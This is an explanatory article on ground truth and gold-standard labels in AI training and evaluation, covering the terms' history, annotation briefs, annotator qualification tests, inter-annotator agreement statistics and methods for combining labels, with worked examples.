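# Ground truth and gold-standard responses in AI training and evaluation

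## What ground truth and gold responses are

In artificial intelligence, ground truth is the set of answers that developers treat as correct when they train or score a model, such as a list of what each photograph shows for a system that sorts photographs, or an answer key for one that takes exams. In writing tasks, the equivalent is a gold response (or gold-standard response), a full answer to a prompt that experts accept as the one to match. Nearly every accuracy figure for an AI system measures how often it agrees with some ground truth, so the figure's value depends on where those answers came from.

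The definition includes the words "treat as correct" because ground truth can be wrong. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define ground truth in their vocabulary of AI terms as the value of the target variable (what a model is meant to predict) for a labelled item, and they note that this value need not match the real-world one (ISO/IEC, 2022).

### The terms, with three examples

Three prompts recur in the sections that follow. One is the factual question "In what year did Richard Nixon take the United States off the gold standard?" This prompt is closed-ended, meaning it has one checkable answer, 1971. A file of such short answers, stored with a set of questions, is an answer key. Wording matters even for a question like this, because without Nixon's name a well-read person could defend another year. *The Lancet*'s essay *The history and fate of the gold standard* (2015) mentions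 preliminary American moves away from gold in the 1930s and a 1976 revision that removed gold from the definition of the dollar.

Another is a comment from an online argument: "People like you should not be allowed to vote." An annotator, someone a developer pays or recruits to label items, has to decide whether the comment is toxic. Its gold label is the category the developer finally accepts, "toxic" or "not toxic", though competent annotators may well disagree about which applies.

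The last is a request: "Write a message to my sister saying that I won't be coming to her wedding." This prompt is open-ended, since many answers would satisfy it. A gold response might be: "Thank you for inviting me. I've thought about it for a long time and I won't be coming. I'm sorry, because I know you wanted everyone there. Can I take you both to dinner afterwards?" Another good writer might leave out the dinner invitation, and the message would serve the sender equally well.

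"Reference" is the broadest of these terms and covers any stored answer, short or long, that someone compares with a model's output. A reference isn't necessarily gold. For example, a dataset builder may have copied it from a website without asking an expert to check it.

In its plan for a pilot of language model tests, the American standards agency NIST (2024) called "ground truth"-style evaluations "irrelevant for measuring accuracy" because people use one model for so many purposes. That is close to right for the wedding message, but it goes too far for the question about Nixon, which someone may ask the same chatbot and which still has an answer key.

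In practice, people use the terms much more loosely than these definitions suggest. An IBM explainer calls ground truth data both the "gold standard" and the "correct answer". In *What is gold standard and what is ground truth?*, written for dentists, Cardoso, Pereira and colleagues (2014) distinguish the terms in a way that makes ground truth the weaker of the two, which few engineers would expect. Their gold standard is the most accurate diagnostic method available, one that somebody has checked, for instance under a microscope. Their ground truth is a set of reference values that nobody has checked or can check, such as the 6.8 megapascals of strength that orthodontists expect from the bond under a brace bracket.

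Clinical researchers also disagree about what "gold standard" means. *A blinded clinical study using a subepidermal moisture biocapacitance measurement device*, which concerns the early detection of pressure injuries, reserves the term for a method without error and calls the best available method a "reference standard". In *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models in Emergency Intensive Care Unit*, the gold standard is a diagnosis on which senior doctors agreed. In *Development and validation of a geographic search filter for PubMed*, it is a set of articles known to be relevant. Brodsky and Lichtenstein (2020), in *The Gold Standard and the Pyrite Principle*, found five meanings in the social sciences, including plain praise and marketing. To know what "gold standard" means in a paper on AI, a reader has to find out who produced the answers and how.

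### Where the words come from

In *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*, Woodhouse (2021) traced "ground truth" to an 1833 poem, where it meant a fundamental truth. The sense relevant here came from aerial reconnaissance. In American military reports from early 1964, the phrase meant the actual conditions beneath an aircraft's sensors. The ground truth required in one report included hourly weather for the day before the flight, flash photographs of the targets, airport logs and an analysis of every exposed material.

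Civilian remote sensing, the study of the Earth's surface from aircraft and satellites, was using the term "ground truth" by 1965. Field crews wrote down what was growing at a site, and analysts compared the notes with images taken from above. Hoffer (1971), in *The Importance of "Ground Truth" Data in Remote Sensing*, reported that the term had already "fallen into disfavor", partly because the crews made mistakes and partly because some of the "ground" data came from photographs taken in the air. Hoffer preferred "surface observations".

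The term "ground truth" probably reached machine learning through satellite mapping. *Procedures for Gathering Ground Truth Information for a Supervised Approach* (Joyce, 1978) is a NASA manual for classifying land cover by computer in images from the Landsat satellites. In a supervised approach, the computer receives data on places whose cover is known, derives a rule that links the sensor readings to the cover, and applies the rule to the rest of the image. Supervised machine learning works the same way on photographs and sentences. In 2021, Woodhouse counted about 6,100 remote-sensing articles that used the term and about 22,300 in computer science and engineering. The term no longer implies that someone visited a site to make observations, and it now covers judgments such as an annotator's label that a comment is toxic.

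Woodhouse wants people in remote sensing to stop using the term "ground truth". The measurement-theory term is "accepted reference value", and calling that value the truth prejudges which of two measurements is wrong when they differ. He allows one exception, membership in a well-defined class. For example, a person standing in a field can tell whether it is wheat.

Quantities are harder, as his example from Greenland shows. Weather stations there record albedo, the share of sunlight that a surface reflects, over a patch of at most 346 square metres. Analysts compared these readings with satellite pixels that each cover about 214,000 square metres. When Ryan and colleagues surveyed the wider area with a drone, they found that the stations overstated its albedo by up to 10%, and that analysts had often blamed such gaps on the satellite. The station instruments worked properly but measured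 too small a patch for studying regional climate. A reference answer in AI can fail in the same way, by being accurate about something other than what the user wanted to know.

"Gold standard" began as a finance term for a controversial system in which the state fixed a currency's value as a quantity of gold. The earliest medical use recorded in *The history and fate of the gold standard* is from a 1975 review of diagnostic criteria for liver disease, when governments had almost finished abandoning the monetary gold standard. In 1982 Alvan Feinstein and Ralph Horwitz, who were defending other methods, called the randomised controlled trial the "unattainable scientific gold standard" for which epidemiology offered a substitute. Goodman (2016), in *Time to come off the gold standard*, counted more than 36,000 articles in the medical database PubMed that used the phrase.

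Claassen (2005), in *The gold standard*, complained that doctors had come to confuse "gold" with "golden", as if the phrase referred to an Olympic medal. In the older sense, a gold standard is the test a field currently compares new ones with, and a better method can replace it. AI uses the term in both senses, so a "gold label" may be simply the label on file, or it may imply that no better label exists.

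### Training target and scoring standard

Developers use ground truth for two jobs. In training, a model receives an input x and produces an output f(x). The training procedure compares f(x) with the stored answer y and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the gap shrinks, and it repeats this over many items. In evaluation, the model receives items that were not in its training data, and the evaluator counts matches:

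accuracy = (number of items for which f(x) = y) ÷ (number of items)

The formula uses y whether or not y is correct, so the accuracy figure doesn't show errors in y. *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (2024) describes the same problem in mapping, where analysts tacitly assume that their reference dataset is perfect, though it rarely is.

Ground truth has been used for both training and scoring since the satellite era. *Ground Truth Sampling and LANDSAT Accuracy Assessment* describes field sampling that supplied data for both developing and checking classifications in a study of where to build nuclear power plants. Using one source for both saves work, but it can hide errors. An error in a training answer pushes the model towards that error, while an error in a scoring answer marks a correct output as wrong. When the same people produced both sets by following the same instructions,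 the model can learn their habitual errors and then be marked correct for repeating them. Keeping the test items separate from the training items, as good practice requires, doesn't prevent this.

### Six sources and what each guarantees

*Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) sorts the origins of ground truth into measurement, expert interpretation, crowd consensus and synthetic data. Calculation and recorded outcomes should also be separate categories.

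Calculation gives the most reliable answers. For example, 17 times 23 is 391 no matter who works it out. But the answer is only guaranteed to be correct for the question as written, so if someone copies the question incorrectly, they will get the correct answer to the wrong question.

Direct measurement gives a reading of a quantity at one place and time, within the instrument's error, but someone still has to turn readings into labels. Högberg and colleagues cite a catalogue of fresh impact craters on Mars whose compilers called a crater fresh only if they had images from before and after the impact. A recent crater would count as "not fresh", however new it looked, if no spacecraft had photographed the spot before the impact.

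The ground truth for a forecast is what later happens. We can score a temperature forecast against the next day's reading, and an estimate of a house's price against what it sells for. Unlike most labels, these outcomes are records of actual events. But they exist only where people let events run their course. A bank, for example, never learns whether the loan applicants it rejected would have repaid.

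Expert judgement guarantees only that qualified people reached a conclusion from the material they had. In the intensive-care study, three senior specialists diagnosed each case independently, and a panel from several specialties decided the cases on which they differed. The three specialists' agreement on the main diagnosis was 0.82 on Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Even with this careful procedure, the doctors' conclusion may not be what the patient had. Radiologists disagree with one another about the same image, and sometimes with their own earlier readings of it.

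Labels from a crowd reflect common perception more than expertise. For ImageNet, the photograph collection behind many advances in computer vision, about 49,000 workers in 167 countries checked whether pictures showed a named thing, and pictures were kept if enough workers agreed. That seems sufficient for a label like "teapot", but it is far from clear that agreement among strangers is the right standard for "toxic".

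The labels on synthetic data can be known with certainty, because whoever made the data put the answer in. For example, researchers who inserted artificial nodules into real lung scans knew where each one was. They could not tell from this whether the artificial nodules resembled real ones closely enough for the test results to apply to patients. If a language model writes both the items and the answers, the answers are no longer certain, and the ground truth is only as reliable as that model.

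### The argument that every ground truth is constructed

Högberg and colleagues argue from cases like these that people always construct ground truth rather than simply find it. People decide which sources count as knowledge, how to interpret observations, which values to record, and who may assign and approve them. Different decisions would have produced a different ground truth for the same task, so Högberg and colleagues speak of "a ground truth", one among several possible.

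Such decisions affected accuracy scores in another Mars project. Researchers trained a model to sort the planet's surface into 14 types of terrain, and it reached 74% accuracy. They then regrouped the same pixels into five broader types and trained a new classifier, which reached 92%. Neither set of labels is inherently right, so planners choosing a rover landing site would have to decide which distinctions matter to them and whether to accept the lower accuracy to keep all 14 types.

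The paper's most telling example is *Mushroom* (1987), a dataset in the University of California, Irvine (UCI) repository that people have used for decades to try out learning algorithms. It holds 8,124 descriptions of gilled mushrooms, each with 22 features, such as cap colour and smell, and a label of edible or poisonous. The descriptions are "hypothetical samples" based on the entries for 23 species in an Audubon Society field guide, not records of mushrooms that anyone picked. The guide classes species as definitely edible, definitely poisonous, or of unknown edibility and not recommended. The dataset's compilers merged the unknown species into the poisonous class, and the data do not show which species these were.

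The merger is sensible caution for somebody deciding what to eat, but it puts an unknown number of false labels into the data for somebody studying which features go with poison. The scores don't reveal this problem. According to *Mushroom Database* (1987), a copy of the documentation prepared for teaching, a rule that calls a mushroom poisonous unless it smells of almond, anise or nothing matches 98.52% of the labels. Adding mushrooms with a green spore print to the poisonous ones raises the figure to 99.41%. But the specimens in the data are invented, and the field guide warns that no simple rule for edibility exists, so nobody should use this one to choose wild mushrooms to eat.

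Högberg and colleagues call the remedy "situated reliability", meaning that a claim that a model is reliable should always name the setting in which it holds. Dataset builders should record the choices they made and what might have changed had they chosen differently. Where they can, they should build more than one ground truth for a problem and report results on each. In one case, some public collections of MRI data had gone through undocumented processing steps that made the task artificially easy, and performance fell by 47% when researchers applied a model to newly collected scans.

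The paper also responds to several opposing views. A pragmatist may hold that the datasets in use are the best available representations of natural facts, and that "constructed" is the wrong word for them. The paper argues that other steps and other people would have produced other labels. Some would treat the expert as an oracle who is always right, or treat the expert or the crowd as a neutral sensor, but the paper points out that observers disagree with one another and are inconsistent in their own judgments. Others hope that more data, or more kinds of data, would remove the problem. The paper replies that performance may improve but the choices remain. Some also object that this documentation is too much work, and the paper responds that others need it to use the data properly.

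The reply to the pragmatist is the weakest of these. It shows that people chose the question and the categories, but not that they chose the answer. Once planners have settled on five terrain types with clear definitions, labeling a pixel of bare rock "sand" is an error, however the labels came about. Woodhouse's wheat field illustrates the same point for measurement. Every ground truth is constructed, but the room for choice varies enormously. With Nixon and the gold standard, the question-writer can vary the wording somewhat but can't choose the date. With the comment about voting, the developer must first decide what "toxic" means, and may find that the definition still doesn't settle the case. For the message to the sister, a gold response has no fact to get right beyond the refusal itself, and its standing depends on the experts who accepted it.

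## The annotation brief and the gold items in it

Once a developer has decided what "toxic" means, annotators have to learn that definition and apply it consistently. The developer sets it out in an annotation brief, the written instructions on what to produce and how it will be judged. Some briefs fit on one screen, while Google's handbook for the people who rate its search results, *General Guidelines* (2025), is 182 pages long. Developers often add gold items, whose answers they already have, to teach annotators the brief and test whether they follow it.

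### What a brief contains

A brief normally opens with its purpose, because annotators rely on it when the rules don't cover a case. Google tells its raters that no single rating moves a page up or down in the search results, and that the ratings measure how well the search engine works overall. It also tells them to represent people in their own locale and to keep their personal opinions, religious beliefs and political views out of their ratings. TREC is a long-running series of shared tests for search systems. Annotators using its *Guidelines for Evaluating the Answers and References Generated by LLMs* must think of themselves as healthcare professionals when they decide whether a medical sentence is understandable.

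The label scheme comes next. It lists the permitted answers and defines each one. The TREC annotators compare each claim in an AI answer with the document the model cited for it. They choose from "supports", "contradicts", "neutral" (the document is on the topic but doesn't settle the claim) and "not relevant". When annotators write responses instead of choosing labels, this part lists what a response must do. For the message to the sister, it might require a plain refusal, no invented excuse and fewer than 80 words.

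Rules for hard cases tell annotators what to do when two requirements conflict. The brief for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, is a well-documented early example. In the final evaluation, annotators ranked model outputs by how helpful, truthful and harmless they were, and for most tasks truth and harmlessness mattered more than helpfulness. An output could still rank higher if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, as long as the task was outside high-stakes fields such as medicine. In borderline cases, annotators chose the output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. But according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the people who labelled the training data had put helpfulness first, so OpenAI trained and evaluated the model against different ground truths.

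No one writing an annotation brief can foresee every hard case. For *SAM 3* (2025), a model that outlines whatever a phrase describes in an image, the developers kept updating the guidelines as the firm that supplied the annotators reported new corner cases, and the firm retrained its staff each time. Updating the guidelines is sensible, but early and late labels may then follow different rules, so the dataset needs a record of which version of the guidelines each annotator used.

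Worked examples should give the item, the gold label and the reason, since an annotator who doesn't know the reason can only look for items that resemble the example. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of AI tutors, crowd workers received jargon-free definitions and two examples for each category of risk. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) proposes a standard form for recording whether a dataset's annotators had instructions, scoring criteria and examples. Examples also go out of date. Google illustrates its handbook with snapshots of webpages because the live pages change, and it tells raters that the information was accurate when it was added.

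A brief also needs a rule for when annotators can answer "cannot say". Without one, an annotator who doesn't know has to guess, and the guess looks like any other label in the dataset. If the rule is too loose, annotators can use it to skip difficult items. For *UrduMMLU* (2026), a set of multiple-choice questions in Urdu, annotators marked an item "unsure" if about a minute of searching didn't resolve it, if two or more options still looked equally plausible after checking, or if it required specialist knowledge that they couldn't quickly acquire. The crowd workers in *SafeTutors* could choose "unsure" only after rereading the definition and examples.

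"Cannot say" is different from a middle label such as "neutral". Annotators for *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) judged whether one statement follows from another, for instance whether a little girl running on a beach must be two years old. An annotator who answers "neutral" may be certain that the first statement leaves her age open. The researchers recorded doubt separately by asking for a reason and a confidence score from 1 to 6 with every label.

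### How the label scheme changes the score

The choice of labels also affects how good a model looks. In the Mars terrain project, 14 types of terrain gave a score of 74% and five gave 92%. Högberg and colleagues describe these figures as accuracies and attribute the higher one to a newly trained classifier, but the mapping team's own account differs on both points. Barrett, Balme and colleagues (2020), in *NOAH-H, a deep-learning, terrain classification system for HiRISE*, report both figures from the final run of one model. The figures are averages, over the terrain types, of a measure of overlap called intersection over union:

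IoU for one type = (pixels that both the model and the experts gave that type) ÷ (pixels that either gave that type)

Merging types raises the IoU without any change in the model. Suppose the experts mark 50 pixels as textured bedrock and 50 as fractured bedrock, and the model gives ten pixels of each type the other label. For each type, the experts and the model agree on 40 of the 60 pixels that at least one of them gave that label, so the IoU is 67%. If we merge the two types into "bedrock", it is 100%. Something like this happened on Mars, where many surface types shade into one another and the model mostly confused types within the same broad group.

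Barrett and colleagues also checked a sample of locations and found 53% correct when they judged pixel by pixel, 72% when they judged the area's landscape as a whole, and 88% when they also grouped the types.

The higher score doesn't mean the map is more useful. *Mawrth Vallis, Mars, classified using the NOAH-H deep-learning terrain classification system* (2023) explains that the team designed its classes around where a rover could drive, and that wind-blown ripples of loose material can impede one. The 14 types separate continuous fields of large ripples from isolated ripples, which a rover might steer around, but the five groups don't. Because the team collected the fine labels first, it could publish both maps. The mushroom dataset includes only merged labels, so its users don't have that choice. When annotators can apply a finer scheme at reasonable cost, collecting the finer labels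 and merging them later is usually better.

### A specimen brief

Here is a short brief for the toxic-comment task, with all of these parts:

> Purpose: Your labels will train and test a news site's filter, which hides toxic comments until a moderator has read them. Judge what the comment does to the people it is about, whether or not you share its politics.
>
> Labels: "Toxic" means that the comment insults, threatens or demeans a person or group, or tells them that they deserve fewer rights than others. "Not toxic" means anything else, including harsh criticism of an argument or a policy. If you hesitate between the two, choose the closer one and tick "close call".
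>
> Hard cases: Swearing alone is not toxic, nor is quoting an insult to object to it. If a comment is sarcastic, label what the writer means.
>
> Example 1: "People like you should not be allowed to vote." Toxic, because it tells the reader that they deserve fewer rights than others.
>
> Example 2: "People with two homes should not be allowed to vote twice." Not toxic, because it proposes the same rule for everyone and demeans nobody.
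>
> Cannot say: Use this only if you can't understand the language, or if the meaning depends on an image or earlier comment that you can't see. Do not use it for close calls.

Example 2 is included because it shares most of its words with Example 1, and without it an annotator might conclude that any remark about taking away votes is toxic. The "close call" box records a finer label that the developer can ignore later. It also avoids a problem in OpenAI's 0-to-2 toxicity scale for InstructGPT, where a score of 1 meant either that the text was slightly toxic or that some people might consider it toxic. Those are different findings, since readers may all agree that a comment is mildly rude but disagree about whether the one about voting is vicious or merely heated.

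The gold label for the comment about voting is "toxic" only because the brief's author chose a definition that covers it. A forum for rough political argument might reserve "toxic" for threats and slurs, which would make the same comment "not toxic".

### Teaching, selecting and checking annotators

Gold items used for teaching come with explanations. In *MultiWorldBench* (2026), each annotator who judged videos first completed 30 practice items, and the researchers went through the wrong or ambiguous answers with them before the real work began. The same items can both teach and test annotators, as the qualification test did in *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces* (2026). But once annotators have seen the explanation for an item, that item can't be used as a secret test.

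In a qualification test, the developer compares a candidate's answers with a key to decide whether to hire them. OpenAI's researchers labelled a set of sensitive texts and looked for candidates who agreed with them about 75% of the time. They also rated candidates' written responses to delicate prompts, with a soft cutoff of 6 out of 7. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) required question writers to score 95% on gold jobs and writers of the scoring criteria to score 90% on a quiz about the guidelines. Passing a quiz is stronger evidence that someone has read the brief than that they can apply it.

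Hidden checks catch annotators who pass the test and then stop paying attention. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) placed two gold recordings at random in each set of tasks, along with one recording that the annotator heard twice. The repeated recording needs no answer key, because it tests whether annotators agree with themselves. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) excluded workers who agreed with experts on fewer than 30% of the hidden tests. A threshold that low removes people who click at random, but passing it is little evidence of good judgement. Researchers can also inspect finished work. *MultiWorldBench* inspected 20% of each batch, and if more than 10% of the inspected answers were wrong, a different annotator relabelled the whole batch.

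Good gold items are expensive. For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) spent about €6,300 of staff time on a gold set describing 72 annotation tasks from research papers, or roughly €88 a task. They started with 61 papers and kept 41, dropping some of the most complicated ones and those where people couldn't settle how many tasks there were. The team that studied user interfaces likewise removed items on which its annotators tied. Removing such items makes the answer keys more reliable but leaves gold items that are easier than the real work, so a good score on them may overstate how well someone handles hard cases.

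### The arithmetic of a ten-item test

Suppose a candidate labels ten comments as toxic or not toxic and needs eight matches with the key to pass. If the candidate is right with probability p on each item, independently of the others, the chance of exactly k matches is

P(k) = C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of ten. For a 90%-accurate annotator, the chances of eight, nine and ten matches are 0.194, 0.387 and 0.349, which add up to 93%. For a 60%-accurate annotator they are 0.121, 0.040 and 0.006, or 17% in total.

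Now suppose that one of the ten keys is wrong. The good annotator matches it only by making a mistake, which happens 10% of the time. In that case, seven matches on the other nine items are enough, and the chance of at least seven is 0.947. Otherwise the annotator needs eight of the nine, and the chance is 0.775. The overall chance of passing is 0.1 × 0.947 + 0.9 × 0.775, or 79%. The same calculation gives the other figures here:

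| Annotator's accuracy | All keys right | One key wrong | Two keys wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 79% | 50% |
| 60% | 17% | 14% | 11% |

Wrong answer keys mostly hurt the good annotators. If two keys are wrong, the test rejects half of those annotators, and the developer will probably blame the applicants.

Even with perfect answer keys, the share of weak annotators among those hired depends on who applies. If 20 good and 80 weak annotators take the test, about 19 good and 13 weak ones pass, so around four in ten of those hired are weak. A longer test helps. With 20 items and a pass mark of 16, the good annotator passes 96% of the time and the weak one 5%. Raising the pass mark instead can exclude many good annotators, because one who is 90% accurate gets at least 19 out of 20 only 39% of the time.

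Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, ran a strict test of this kind on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. To find people to judge summaries of articles, they admitted only workers with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. The 200 who took part studied definitions with good and bad examples, restated the instructions in their own words, and judged three summaries on six yes-or-no criteria. The researchers compared these judgements with their own and allowed one mistake. Sixty-two workers failed an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers, and only 26 of the 200 passed the test.

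Those 26 workers could then take on ten longer tasks, with 40 summaries in all, and 12 finished them. Finishing was the only requirement, so this stage selected for stamina more than skill. One of the 12 submitted most of their scores in less time than it takes to read the article. The whole process cost $514, or about $43 for each worker kept.

In a later task, eight of the selected workers reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.53 with one another, compared with 0.08 among workers who hadn't gone through the selection. On a sample of 50 questions, the selected workers' scores had a correlation of 0.03 with the experts' scores. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, which is too wide to show whether the workers shared the experts' judgement.

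### Do gold items teach people to guess what the author wants?

Annotators who must match an answer key to keep their jobs have a reason to learn the preferences of the person who wrote it. Those who disagree with that person either adapt or fail the test, so the remaining annotators agree with one another partly because the developer selected them for it. This does no harm for the question about Nixon, because everyone agrees that the answer is 1971. For the comment about voting, the developer could end up with labels from fifty annotators that reflect only one person's opinion.

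One reply is that the job may be to match a particular person's standard. hamel.dev's *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025) advises most small and medium-sized companies to appoint a single expert as a "benevolent dictator" on quality, such as a psychologist for a mental health chatbot. This is reasonable if the company says openly whose standard it is using. It is much less convincing for a filter that serves readers in several countries, and the article allows for more annotators when a company works across cultures.

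Briefs can also reduce the guessing. Google's instruction to set aside personal opinions gives raters something to aim for other than the author's taste, though they still have to imagine what people in their locale think. Asking for reasons lets a developer check effort without prescribing an answer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected people's preferences between AI responses and required annotators to justify 28% of their choices in writing. The researchers removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed quality checks for problems such as copied text and reasons that an AI seemed to have written.

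A brief can also leave room for disagreement. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), annotators sorted video segments into normal and abnormal, with a working definition and room for judgement, and the researchers treated their disagreements as information. *SAM 3* allows for several valid readings of a phrase, and used three annotators to review each item in its gold benchmark.

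The objection is right about gold items that the brief doesn't settle. If annotators can't work out the reason for a gold label from the written rules, the item tests whether they can guess what the developer was thinking, and it belongs in a discussion with them instead of a pass-or-fail test. A developer can find such items easily by giving the brief to a competent colleague who didn't help write it and seeing which gold labels they fail to match. Each mismatch points to a missing rule, a wrong label or a difference of opinion.

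People who use the finished labels often can't tell whether anyone took such care. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers frequently reported how researchers recruited annotators and how much the annotators labelled, but often left out whether the annotators had any training, especially when the papers evaluated models.

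## Combining several annotators' labels into one

Annotators who have passed a test on the brief still give different labels to some items. If a dataset allows only one gold label per item, the developer needs a rule for combining them. The usual rules are to choose the most common label, to send disputed items to another reviewer (adjudication), or to give more weight to annotators who seem more reliable. All of these rules assume that each item has one right answer. When competent people interpret an item differently, the developer may do better to keep all the labels.

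### Majority vote

If three annotators label "People like you should not be allowed to vote" and two of them choose "toxic", the gold label under majority vote is "toxic". An odd number of annotators prevents ties when there are two possible labels, but with three or more labels the developer needs a rule for breaking ties, such as asking another annotator.

The case for voting is arithmetical. Say each annotator is right on 80% of items and their errors are independent, so that one annotator's mistake on an item makes the others no more likely to be wrong about it. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

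0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

Three annotators therefore reach 89.6%, and five would reach 94.2%.

Shared misconceptions reduce or remove this gain. If all three annotators mislabel the same 20% of comments because they take sarcasm literally, and get everything else right, each is 80% accurate and so is their majority vote. If they are each still 80% accurate but share a mistake on only 10% of comments and err independently on the rest, the vote is right about 87% of the time. Adding more annotators with the same misconception cannot raise that above 90%.

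### Adjudication

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared voting with adjudication on photographs of the retina, which doctors use to screen for eye disease caused by diabetes. Three retina specialists graded each photograph independently, then discussed those they disagreed on until they reached a consensus. Measured against that consensus, the individual specialists found between 74% and 82% of the moderate or worse cases, and their majority vote found 88.1%. The rest emerged only in discussion. Graders can misread a photograph, for example by mistaking dust on the camera lens for a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. The standard definitions also left the boundaries between grades unclear, and the specialists settled many disputes by agreeing on more precise definitions.

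The comparison makes adjudication look a little better than it is, because the same three people cast the votes and produced the consensus. A discussion can also end because one person is more senior or more stubborn. Some projects skip the discussion and let a senior reviewer decide, which is quicker but makes one person's opinion the gold label on the hardest items. Since reviewers normally see only disputed items, adjudication doesn't catch a mistake that every annotator made.

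Even so, the majority labels had hidden much of the benefit of sharper images. When Krause and colleagues scored the model against those labels, sharper images seemed to improve its detection of mild or worse disease by only about 1%. Against the adjudicated labels, its AUC (a measure of how well it ranks diseased eyes above healthy ones, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.952 to 0.984. The specialists adjudicated only the 3,737 images used for tuning the model and the 1,958 used for testing it, while more than 1.6 million training images kept their ordinary grades. That is a sensible use of experts' time, since an error in a test label distorts the score directly.

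### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Developers usually also measure how often annotators agree, and the raw percentage can mislead them. In an example from the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, two observers each agree with a third on 80 items out of 100, although one of the two answers "no" every time. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

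κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level expected by chance. The observer who always answers "no" gets 0, and the other observer gets 0.375.

Now take two annotators who must say whether each of 100 comments is toxic. Both say yes to 45 and no to 35, and they split on the other 20, with each of them saying yes to ten. Raw agreement is 0.80. Each annotator said yes 55 times and no 45 times, so two people answering at random with those frequencies would agree at a rate of

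p_e = 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.505

and kappa is (0.80 − 0.505) ÷ (1 − 0.505), or about 0.60. A common rule of thumb puts that at the border between "moderate" and "good" agreement.

Cohen's kappa is for two annotators who both label every item. Crowdsourced data rarely look like that, and Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, sets out a statistic that allows any number of annotators, missing labels, and ordered or numerical scales:

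α = 1 − D_o ÷ D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected if the pooled labels were assigned at random. For the 100 comments above, alpha is also about 0.60. The choice matters more on a scale such as OpenAI's 0-to-2 toxicity score, where 0 against 2 is a worse disagreement than 0 against 1. In Krippendorff's example, four observers give 12 items values from 1 to 5, with seven values missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the values are treated as category names and 0.849 if they are treated as numbers, because most disagreements are between neighbouring values.

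Both statistics fall when one category is rare. Two annotators who are each 90% accurate, with independent errors, have an expected kappa of 0.64 if half the comments are toxic but only 0.25 if 5% are. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, use the same effect to argue, correctly, that a low kappa doesn't prove the labels are bad. However, their example figure of −0.05 is too low because they calculate chance agreement from the true shares of the two categories, 95% and 5%. Annotators who are wrong on 10% of items would use the rare label about 14% of the time, which lowers chance agreement from 0.905 to 0.76.

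### Why high agreement does not show correctness

A high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are good either, because it compares annotators only with one another, not with the truth. If all the annotators look up the year of Nixon's decision on the same mistaken webpage, they will all give the same wrong year. Passonneau and Carpenter give the extreme case of two annotators who get every yes-or-no item wrong and therefore always agree.

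Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide the error in a label into three parts, which come from the difficulty of the item, the annotator's lasting tendencies, and temporary causes such as tiredness. Temporary lapses, and lasting tendencies that differ between annotators, tend to cause disagreement. But a difficult item can lead all the annotators to the same wrong answer, which raises the agreement score.

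A model's agreement with itself has the same weakness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests in which OpenAI models answered each question 50 times, including questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice problems. When GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases. More consistent answers were somewhat more often correct in every condition tested, but consistency was far too weak a signal to replace an answer key.

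### Weighting annotators by reliability

Majority vote gives careful and careless annotators equal weight. If one annotator is 90% accurate and two others are 60% accurate, with independent errors, the majority is right only 79% of the time, so the developer would do better to use the first annotator's labels alone.

It is better still to weigh each label by how much evidence it provides. Suppose the 90%-accurate annotator calls a comment toxic and the other two call it not toxic. Suppose also that the prior odds are even, meaning that half of all comments are toxic, and that each annotator is equally accurate on both kinds. The good annotator's label is nine times as likely if the comment is toxic as if it isn't (0.9 ÷ 0.1). Each of the other labels is two-thirds as likely (0.4 ÷ 0.6). The odds that the comment is toxic are therefore

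9 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4

Odds of 4 to 1 are a probability of 0.8, so the single good annotator outweighs the two weaker ones. It would take six weaker annotators to outweigh the good one.

This calculation needs each annotator's error rates, and the developer often has no answer key from which to work them out. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate them from the labels alone. Their problem was patient records that several doctors had taken. In their model, π(k) is the share of items whose true category is k, and θ_j(k, l) is the probability that annotator j gives the label l to such an item. If annotator 1 gave the label y₁, annotator 2 gave y₂ and so on, then

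P(true category is k) ∝ π(k) × θ₁(k, y₁) × θ₂(k, y₂) × …

The symbol ∝ means that we divide the results by their sum so they add up to 1. The model can make good use of a biased annotator's labels because it has separate error rates for each category. For example, an annotator who labels almost everything "toxic" gives little information with that label but a lot when they choose "not toxic". An annotator who answers without reading has no effect on the result.

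The estimation alternates between the true labels and the error rates:

1. Start with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat the guess as correct, and count how often each annotator gives each label to items of each category.
3. Put those error rates into the formula to get new probabilities for every item's true label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the probabilities as the new guess, until the numbers stop changing.

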